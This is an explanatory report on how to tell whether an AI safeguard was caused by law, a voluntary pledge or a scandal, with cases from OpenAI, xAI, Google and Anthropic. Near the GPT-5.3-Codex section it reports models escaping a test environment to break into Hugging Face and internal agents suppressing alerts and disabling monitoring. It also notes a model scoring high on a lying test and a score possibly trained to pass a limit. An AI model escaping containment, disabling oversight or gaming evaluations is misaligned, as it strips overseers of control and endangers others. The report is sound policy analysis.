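# Attributing a deployed AI safeguard to regulation, a voluntary pledge or a scandal

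## What it means to credit a safeguard to an outside pressure

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) add safeguards to their systems to limit harm, such as content filters, age checks, watermarks on generated images, tests before release and restrictions on who may use a model. Many safeguards appear soon after a government passes a law, a group of companies signs a public pledge or the press exposes a scandal. Attribution is the claim that one of these pressures caused a safeguard to exist, or caused its date, form or reach. Politicians, journalists and companies make such claims, often based on timing alone.

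In a typical case, a newspaper reports that people are using a chatbot to write threatening letters, the company switches on a filter three weeks later, and commentators credit the newspaper. The sequence is evidence for their claim, because a cause must come before its effect, but it does not show that the company would have left the chatbot unfiltered without the story. The engineers may have finished the filter a month earlier, or a regulator may have written to the company in the same week. The company may also have announced a filter that most users still do not have.

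### Baseline and counterfactual

A safeguard counts as deployed once it is operating for the users or models it should cover; a press release or a new line in a policy is not enough. External pressure means a law or a regulator's action, a voluntary pledge to a government, or a public scandal, including the lawsuits and press coverage it brings.

The baseline, B, is the company's practice before the pressure began. The counterfactual, Y₀, is what the company would have done without the pressure. People often treat the two as the same, which causes much faulty attribution. If Y₁ is what the company did under the pressure, a before-and-after comparison gives Y₁ − B, but attribution requires Y₁ − Y₀. These are equal only if Y₀ equals B, meaning the company would not have changed its practice without the pressure. That is a poor assumption for firms that release new models several times a year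 and revise their safeguards along with them.

Nobody can observe Y₀. Evaluators usually estimate it from a group or time period that the intervention did not affect, an approach that the UK Government's *Test and Learn* sets out for public policy. A companion guide, the UK Government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, places random assignment among the strongest designs for establishing attribution. But researchers cannot randomly assign scandals to AI companies, and companies choose whether to sign a pledge. Claims about AI safeguards therefore rest on weaker designs and on what researchers can learn about a company's plans.

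### Existence, date, form and reach

"The scandal caused the filter" can mean four things. The outside pressure may be the reason the safeguard exists at all. It may have brought forward a safeguard that was coming anyway. It may have shaped how the safeguard works and how strict it is. Or it may have extended the safeguard to more users, products, countries or models.

A hypothetical company sells a voice-cloning tool. In January its engineers schedule a consent check for September. The check will require customers to upload a recording of the speaker agreeing to the cloning, but only in the company's own app, not in the version it licenses to other software firms. In April a newspaper reports that fraudsters are using the tool to impersonate people's grandchildren by phone. The story prompts the engineers to notice that a fraudster could use the tool itself to forge the consent recording.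 In May the company switches on a check, still only in its own app, that requires the speaker to read a random sentence live.

A consent check was already due in September, so the newspaper did not cause one to exist. It brought the date forward by four months and changed the check's form, but not its reach. The credit also changes over time. In June the newspaper deserves credit for the whole check, but by October only for the live sentence, because the weaker version would have been running by then. An outsider who saw only the April story and the May launch would probably credit the newspaper with everything.

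### Four instruments

Claims about AI safeguards often cite two pledges, a code of practice and a statute. Whether one of these is binding affects how strong a motive it gave the company, and any reporting it provides for affects how much evidence it leaves.

The White House commitments are eight voluntary promises that companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Signatories promised to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points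 out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether they kept the promises.

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France, explaining how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories also commit to telling the public how they are implementing the commitments, except where the information would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial detail.

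The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), falls between a pledge and a law. Signing is optional, but following the code is one way to meet obligations under the EU's AI Act that bind every provider, signatory or not. The Commission has been able to enforce those obligations with fines since 2 August 2026. The documentation the code calls for goes mainly to the EU's AI Office, national authorities and firms that build on the models, so the public sees less of it than regulators do.

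California's SB 53 is legally binding. It was signed on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and outsiders will get only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

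### Compliance and effectiveness

Attribution is easy to confuse with compliance, which is simply a match between conduct and a rule. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, argued that the match alone tells an observer almost nothing about cause. For most of the history of the international whaling treaties, governments set the total catch at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect and the treaties changed almost nothing. (Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so some of the compliance existed only on paper.)

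The choice of baseline can produce the same result. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which measured cuts in greenhouse gas emissions against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had plunged before it ratified the treaty because the Soviet economy had collapsed. The scope clause of the White House commitments raises a similar problem. In July 2023, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company that released a less powerful model could keep those promises by doing nothing. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

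A rule can also change behavior without securing compliance. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet the limit seems to slow them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months, according to figures that Raustiala cites. Most of those drivers came from out of state, and the missing limit may have attracted some of them, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who was driving. The effect was larger in Los Angeles. In the late 1980s the city could break federal ozone limits on 180 days in a year, and the estimate for 1999 was under 60. Few people would say that the Clean Air Act had done nothing, even though the city was still in breach.

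Compliance and attribution thus vary independently. The table applies Meyer's four combinations to a company that has pledged to publish a safety framework.

| | The pledge changed the company's conduct | The pledge changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The company complied** | It wrote and published a framework that it would not otherwise have written. | It had published a framework before the pledge, or would have done so anyway. |
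| **The company did not comply** | It published a partial framework, short of the pledge but more than it would otherwise have produced. | It published nothing, and would have published nothing. |

Public records are mostly useful for checking whether a company did what was asked of it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists which Seoul signatories have published a framework and which have not. To judge whether the pledge made a difference, a reader also needs to know what the companies would have done without it, which the index was not designed to show. Companies can meet a commitment without changing what they do. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on the White House pledge, found that several satisfied its watermarking items only because they made no audio or image models to watermark.

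Whether an outside pressure caused a safeguard is a separate question from whether the safeguard is effective, meaning that it reduces the harm. A scandal may be the sole cause of a watermark that anyone can crop out, and a company may build an excellent filter with no outside prompting. In the legal literature, however, Raustiala and Meyer both use "effectiveness" for the change in behaviour that a rule induces, which this report treats as a question of attribution. Meyer calls a law effective when it is a "but-for cause" of later conduct, meaning that the conduct would have been different without it. Raustiala prefers this narrower meaning partly because so many factors affect whether a problem gets solved that they are often impossible to disentangle.

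### Who needs the answer

Legislators need to know what led to a safeguard when they choose between binding and voluntary rules. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. That finding supports the statute more as a way to improve the form and reach of frameworks than as a way to create them. Whether earlier pledges led to the frameworks is a separate question, and a legislature could use the answer to judge how much to expect from the next pledge. When the first White House commitments appeared, Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it unclear how much force such commitments would have without legislation. Two years later, Wang and colleagues still saw little empirical evidence on the merits of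 either binding or voluntary rules.

Courts applying SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers must consider what the employer would have done otherwise. The employee must first show, on the balance of the evidence, that a violation of the whistleblower section was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The statute puts the burden of proving the counterfactual on the party that holds the records, while public debate about safeguards has no such rule.

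Regulators have limited staff and must decide where enforcement makes a difference. A regulator that counts every compliant company as a success may focus on companies that would have behaved well anyway. It may also dismiss a demanding rule as a failure because many companies break it, even though the rule has changed how all of them behave.

The companies have their own interest in this attribution, because a safeguard that exists only because of outside pressure is the first candidate for removal when the pressure ends. They are also best placed to supply the evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to clarify which of their actions they would not have taken without it.

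### Four obstacles

A company may announce a safeguard and never deploy it, in which case there is nothing to attribute. It may have planned or deployed the safeguard before the pressure began. The company or government that claims credit may hold the only records that could confirm the claim. Several pressures may also arrive together, as they did before xAI restricted image generation in its Grok chatbot in January 2026, so the timing fits each equally well.

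## Measures announced but not shipped, and how to check

A company promises a safeguard, builds it, releases it to some users, extends it to everyone it should cover, and keeps it working as the product changes. Work can stop at any stage, and there is nothing to attribute until the safeguard is running. Companies usually publicise the promise and say less about the later stages, so outsiders need different evidence for each one.

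| Stage | Evidence an outsider can obtain | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | A dated announcement, policy or pledge, preferably in an archived copy | Whether anyone is working on it |
| Built | Technical papers, the system card (a safety report that a developer publishes with a model), leaked documents, accounts from staff | Whether any user has it |
| Released to some users | Release notes, help pages, tests from a few accounts | Which users, products or countries go without it |
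| Released to all | The same test from different accounts, countries, price plans and apps | Whether it will last |
| Still working months later | The same test at regular intervals | Why the results changed, if they did |

Outsiders can test safeguards that users encounter directly, such as filters and age checks, but not software that monitors how a model behaves when the company's own employees use it. They can learn about that software only from what the company discloses, what staff reveal and what regulators or courts can force the company to disclose.

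Even a published test may not cover the version that users get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released that February, reports 3,526 hours of attempts to defeat a monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests. The testers worked with earlier models, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration a few times during the testing. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly, but outsiders cannot verify that.

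### Promised or built, but not released

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and other rights holders identify their work and say whether the company could train its models on it. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) gave the release date as "by 2025". Creators had been fiercely criticising OpenAI over its training data, and a writer that month could easily have reported that they had won an opt-out, though OpenAI had only announced the tool.

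OpenAI missed its deadline for Media Manager, its planned opt-out tool for creators. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reports that OpenAI had stopped mentioning the tool, and that its last update came in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", and could not remember anyone working on it. Media Manager does not appear to have launched since. Pressure from creators may well have led OpenAI to announce the tool, but it did not produce an opt-out. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool even if it launched.

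In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark for ChatGPT and held it back. Such a watermark nudges a model's choice of words into a pattern that a detector can later recognise. OpenAI replied that it was still weighing the risks, including that people could remove the mark by having another model reword the text, and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. OpenAI had signed the White House commitments, but their watermarking promise covers only audio and visual content, so holding back the text watermark did not break it. Outsiders testing ChatGPT could not have told whether OpenAI had an unreleased watermark or none at all.

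### xAI's limit on lying

A safety framework often contains safeguards that take effect only when a model crosses some limit. Until one does, outsiders cannot tell whether the company will enforce the limit. A chance to test xAI's limit came within a week.

Under the Seoul pledge, xAI committed to publishing a framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft that was mostly placeholders, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. It barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when a prompt gives it a reason to. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

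xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply, because it had designed the model for coding. There is something to this, since a test built around conversation may reveal little about a tool that mostly edits software. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do. If xAI is right, the limit never reached coding models, and if Gallagher is right, xAI ignored it. In neither case did it keep Grok Code Fast 1 off the market. The Seoul pledge may deserve some credit for the document, but not for a working limit on that model.

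A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls just inside the limit only if it is a rate of lying. We would expect a score that close if xAI had trained the model to pass, but it could also be a coincidence, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the company had promised a particular safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, it calls for safeguards against misalignment during "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

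GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring internal use of such models for five months. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not block a harmful action, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it also had no robust test for it.

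The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that proxy tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

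The text partly supports both readings. The framework sets out its rules in a table, and the safeguards column does not mention autonomy. That column does limit the safeguards against misuse to external deployment, so the drafters evidently knew how to add a condition when they wanted one. The phrase "in conjunction with" a long-range autonomy capability appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. But the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which gives some support to the idea that a safeguard applies only where its risk does. The critics' reading seems more natural, and OpenAI conceded that its wording could give that impression.

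The evidence on autonomy is mixed too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to the model and, according to OpenAI, saw it produce new results after tens of hours of work. That still falls short of the framework's definition, which requires a model to manage something like a whole cyberattack without direction.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticized the whole document more harshly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified the framework's provisions by strength and concluded that it does not require any of the safeguards it requests, partly because OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of the company's safety group. They were judging a voluntary policy, before SB 53 took effect and made the wording of one table a legal question.

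OpenAI itself disclosed that in February 2026 its internal monitoring did not meet the standard in question. For attribution, this matters more than the dispute over the wording, because nobody could credit SB 53, or anything else, with a safeguard of that standard, whatever OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI changed the monitoring after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The following month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that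 its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributed the added urgency to the attack and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level.

By autumn there was doubt about whether the monitoring was reliable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) relays a statement by the state's attorney general that OpenAI had reported a serious failure in early October, in which agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, still lists close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment, but outsiders cannot test that claim through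 a product account.

The February allegation appears to be unresolved. The attorney general's office told Nolan at the time that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, opens with the July attack and cites state law on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Any future case under SB 53 may depend on different wording, because OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match legal requirements.

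### Repeating the same test

When users interact with a safeguard directly, behavioural monitoring can show whether it works and roughly when it started. To date the filter on the hypothetical chatbot that wrote threatening letters, a tester could write 100 requests for such letters and 100 harmless requests, such as complaints to a landlord. Every Monday the tester sends the same 200 requests to the same model with the same settings and counts the refusals in each group. If the chatbot refuses 10 of the requests for threatening letters one Monday and 90 the next, the filter was probably turned on during that week. The harmless requests serve as a control. If refusals of those also jump, the model may have become more cautious about everything.

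Testers have to record a baseline beforehand. Retests after a scandal, like those of Grok in January 2026, can show whether a restriction works, but not how the system behaved before the scandal.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues built such a system, AI Watchman, and described it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They chose 421 social issues, 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. They matched the issues to 3,121 Wikipedia articles and fixed the version of each so that later edits could not affect the results. Every two weeks they sent the articles to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me", and they added GPT-5 after its release in August 2025. A program searched the replies for error codes and phrases that signal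 a refusal. Each week they also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text.

The models repeated most of the encyclopedia articles, which rarely break a content policy. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of them and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which is consistent with OpenAI's public statement that the newer model would refuse less. Other shifts came without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rate on the same topic reached 30% about a week later.

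These percentages are based on few articles. Two new refusals account for GPT-5's whole rise on abortion, which implies about ten articles in the category. Models' answers also vary between runs, so Dai and colleagues sent several articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time. It refused "Abortion" 88 times and dodged the request the other 12 times. It never refused a control article, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular rounds, so a single run can miss a refusal that usually happens. The repeats were all done after the rise, so they show that GPT-4.1 was refusing consistently in September, but the earlier rate is still based on single runs. Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion refusals "did likely increase".

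Refusals are hard to count. 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the article's length, yet the model repeated more than 380 articles longer than one it had refused for that reason. The published rates also leave out replies that avoid the task without openly refusing, such as summaries or substituted text. DeepSeek, for example, replaced a passage on Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. OpenAI is moving towards partial answers like these, so a falling refusal rate may reflect a change of style more than a change in what the model will discuss. Cost also limits testing. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees, and that enough repeats to calculate margins of error could easily cost a hundred times as much.

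Even so, a break in such a series dates a safeguard better than a press release does, because it places the change between two rounds of testing. A company may announce a safeguard months before it takes effect or, as with Media Manager, never ship it. A break can also show which models changed. GPT-5's refusals on Israel did not rise when GPT-4.1's did, a difference that a general announcement could easily have hidden.

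Dates of this quality are most useful for ruling out causes. AI Watchman had recorded GPT-5's new refusals by 2 September 2025, the day before Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication, so the bill's passage cannot have caused them. The debate before the vote, which was already national news, could still have caused them.

The series cannot show why OpenAI's models changed, or whether anyone at the company intended the change. A deliberate policy, a routine update with side effects or an experiment on one model could each produce the same jump. Dai and colleagues say that they can only speculate about the abortion refusals, and that some of the patterns they found may be artefacts of randomness or of other system updates. The models' own explanations don't help either. GPT-5 objected to "potentially dangerous procedural details" in the abortion articles, but models produce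 such phrases because of their training, and the phrases don't record what the company decided. Evidence of motive has to come from the company's plans, records or staff.

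## Measures already planned or in use before the pressure

A safeguard can work as promised without being a result of the pressure credited for it, because the company was already using it or had already decided to build it. This is especially likely with pledges, since companies agree most readily to what they already do. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article that the education company DeepLearning.AI published soon after the first White House pledge, notes that the administration worked out the terms in consultation with technology leaders. The article says that, apart from watermarking, most of the promises seemed fairly easy to keep and some signatories might already be keeping them.

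Practice also changes over time without any pledge. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, practitioners mostly described improvised work, such as one enthusiast testing a model for bias, or a team doing so after a public incident. Studies published from 2023 onwards describe dedicated staff, routine tests and internal policies. A company that set up a testing team in 2024 was following this industry trend, so its practice in 2022 is a poor guide to what it would have done in 2024 without a particular pledge or scandal. Outside pressure may have helped cause the trend, but that would be years of pressure on a whole industry rather than a single pledge or scandal.

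### The White House pledge, item by item

Dated records for several of the promises in the pledge of 21 July 2023 show what some of the seven original signatories were doing beforehand. The row on provenance concerns C2PA, a coalition whose technical standard attaches a signed record to an image file, listing the image's origin and edits.

| Promise | Before the pledge | After the pledge |
|---|---|---|
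| Testing by outside experts | OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. | In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute early access to new models. |
| Provenance records | Microsoft co-founded C2PA in February 2021, and the coalition published its first full standard in January 2022. | Google joined C2PA in February 2024, and OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images that month. |
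| Watermarks | Google said in May 2023 that it was building watermarking into its models. | Google launched SynthID, an invisible watermark for images, on 29 August 2023. |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023 that excluded harmful answers from its models. | Google extended its bounty to attacks specific to generative AI in October 2023. |
| Sharing safety information | The companies were negotiating the pledge. | Four signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later. |

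Outside testing is the clearest case of a practice that predates the pledge. OpenAI described its testing in the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, so it could not have written that account to suit a pledge made in July. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, also tested versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before the pledge, but this covers only two of the seven companies. The law firm Slaughter and May assumed in 2023 that the signatories already tested their models before release, and pointed out that the pledge did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. Companies can easily satisfy such a vague pledge with testing they already do.

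Google was probably already developing SynthID before the July pledge. It launched the watermark 39 days after the pledge, which is very little time to design one that survives cropping and compression, and it had talked about watermarking at its developer conference on 10 May. But companies were under pressure before July. Ee and O'Brien mention that Vice President Harris met the heads of leading AI companies in May. That meeting took place on 4 May, six days before Google's conference. Google's statement therefore belongs to the baseline only if the pressure is dated from the pledge rather than the meeting. The meeting could have prompted Google to mention watermarking at the conference, but six days is hardly enough to start a research project.

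The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, raises the same difficulty. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI can't have set it up in the five days after the pledge was announced, so they must have started earlier. But they already knew what they were about to promise, and may have created the forum to show that they were acting on the pledge. Amazon, Meta and Inflection also signed but were not founding members, which suggests that signing alone did not lead a company to join.

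For bounties, the change to explain is their wider scope. The pledge called for rewards that covered unsafe behaviour by AI systems, and companies could add those systems to existing bounty programmes. OpenAI's programme fell short of this in July 2023. Google's expansion that October matched the pledge in both content and timing, so it is more plausible to credit the pledge with that expansion than with the existence of bounties in general.

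Microsoft started work on provenance records more than two years before the pledge, whereas Google and OpenAI took up the C2PA standard about seven months after it. By then, both also faced pressure from a year of major elections and the EU's coming rules on labelling AI-generated content. The pledge may therefore have led Google and OpenAI to adopt provenance records, but it did not lead Microsoft to do so.

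Defenders of the pledge can argue that it did not need to introduce new practices, because a public promise can make an existing practice harder to abandon and spread it to companies that lack it. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns how long a practice lasts and how widely it spreads, so it needs its own evidence. A researcher could test whether the pledge spread a practice by checking whether signatories that lacked it in July 2023 adopted it sooner than similar companies that never signed. Later scores of signatories' conduct, such as those by Wang and colleagues, cannot settle this without a July 2023 score for comparison. To test whether the pledge made a practice harder to abandon, the researcher would have to wait until keeping it became expensive.

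### Acting before a rule binds

Companies often change before a law takes effect because they expect it. This is called anticipation, and it can make the law's effect look smaller than it was. Suppose a legislature passes a law in March that requires age checks from the following January. Two of the ten companies it covers already have age checks, seven add them between April and December, and the last adds them in January. Comparing December with January shows a rise from nine companies to ten, so the law appears to have done almost nothing. Comparing March with January shows a rise from two to ten. Even March may be too late a starting point if some companies began work when a legislator introduced the bill.

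Deng and colleagues conclude from their review that the prospect of regulation can change how companies behave before anyone enforces it. In the studies they cover, practitioners seeking money and staff for responsible AI work told their managers that the company would need this work to operate in regulated markets. They cited laws already in force, such as the EU's data protection regulation, and laws still to come, such as the EU's AI Act. The argument worked particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments.

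This is good evidence that companies anticipate rules, but weaker evidence of how much that achieves. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. An engineer who won a budget by citing a future law knows which argument she made, but may not know why the executives agreed. Many of the changes practitioners describe are also internal, such as new roles, policies and review committees, and Deng and colleagues warn that these can become symbolic compliance that leaves the product unchanged. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Those companies probably anticipate rules too, but the review offers little direct evidence of it.

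It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company added a safeguard in anticipation of a law or had planned it anyway, since in both cases the safeguard arrives before the law takes effect. The safeguard's design can help distinguish the two, because a company anticipating a law has reason to copy the draft's definitions and thresholds and to change its design when legislators amend them. Similarly, if a company stops work on a safeguard after a governor vetoes the bill that would have required it, the bill was probably the motive. A company that continues the work probably had other reasons, or expects another bill.

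### Laws modelled on company practice

Companies also influence legislators. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice were all developed later, and all three call for documents of this kind. Gallagher argues that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, so they gave the frameworks legal weight and left the substance to the companies. SB 53's finding that published frameworks were already best practice supports this.

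A match between a law and company conduct does not show which came first. Most of the largest developers had a framework on the day California's SB 53 took effect, but the law matched their conduct largely because legislators had copied the idea from them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers will already have frameworks because California requires them. It may add other duties, but it can hardly be the reason the frameworks exist.

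The companies wrote their first frameworks while governments were openly discussing regulation, so the order is less simple than these dates suggest. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, list the hope of influencing or delaying regulation among firms' reasons for joining voluntary environmental schemes. An AI company could have had the same hope. If so, the expected laws helped produce the frameworks, which then served as the model for the laws.

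A law's contribution is easiest to see where it departs from earlier practice. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents, for example, was new to developers. Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, a critic of the company, Anthropic wrote the framework specifically to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the policy because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. On this account, SB 53 led to the framework but not to the more detailed commitments in the older policy.

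SB 53 did not lock in all of Anthropic's existing practice. In February 2026, with the law in force, Anthropic dropped the strictest promise in its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The law made it harder for Anthropic to have no framework at all, but it lets the company decide most of what goes in the framework.

### OpenAI's parental controls

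On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve. Storyboard18's *OpenAI to introduce parental controls on ChatGPT following teen suicide case* (2025) reports that the company had announced parental controls by 29 August. It described them in detail on 2 September, promised to release them within a month, and released them on 29 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

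OpenAI launched parental controls in ChatGPT only 34 days after the lawsuit, and Reuters' *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025) reported the launch as "following a lawsuit".

OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that its work on users in distress had "already been underway", and that "earlier this year" it had begun building more ways for families to use ChatGPT together. The post is weak evidence on its own because OpenAI published it a week after the lawsuit, when it had an obvious interest in appearing to have acted already.

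Part of the account has better support, because OpenAI was already working on users' wellbeing before the lawsuit. On 4 August, three weeks earlier, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was convening experts in mental health and youth development. But the August announcement did not promise parental controls, and the public evidence that these were already planned still comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

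The September post is also vague about which features OpenAI had already begun. It lists four: parents can link their account to a teenager's, set rules for how ChatGPT responds, switch off functions such as memory, and receive an alert when the system detects acute distress. The first three are common in family settings on other products. The alert is much closer to the facts of the Raine case, and OpenAI could have added it after the lawsuit to ordinary family settings it was already building in the spring.

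Even if OpenAI started work on parental controls before the lawsuit, outside pressure could still have prompted that work. ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Plans for New ChatGPT Parental Controls* reports that Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, had already introduced parental controls after a Florida mother sued it over her son's suicide. OpenAI could have been responding to that case or to its competitor's controls.

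California's legislature had also been considering SB 243, a bill to regulate companion chatbots, since January 2025. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after OpenAI launched its parental controls, with effect from January 2026. The signing came too late to cause the launch, but OpenAI could have anticipated the law. That explanation is less likely for the parental controls because SB 243 requires a protocol for conversations about suicide and regular break reminders for minors, but does not require a way for parents to link accounts. The break reminders OpenAI introduced in August are closer to the bill's requirements.

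On this evidence, the lawsuit probably affected when OpenAI introduced parental controls. A week after the parents sued, OpenAI published a 120-day plan and said it was making a focused effort to launch as many improvements as possible that year. The lawsuit may also have affected the form of the controls, through the distress alert. It is unclear whether ChatGPT would have had parental controls without the lawsuit, and dated design documents would be better evidence than any public statement. Later changes need separate explanations. A lawsuit about suicide does not obviously explain why OpenAI extended the alerts in July 2026 to further situations, including cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity.

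### A precedent in numbers: the 33/50 programme

Environmental economists have studied the baseline problem with far better data. In February 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the voluntary 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The national targets were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and companies faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA measured the cuts against 1988 levels, about three years before the programme began.

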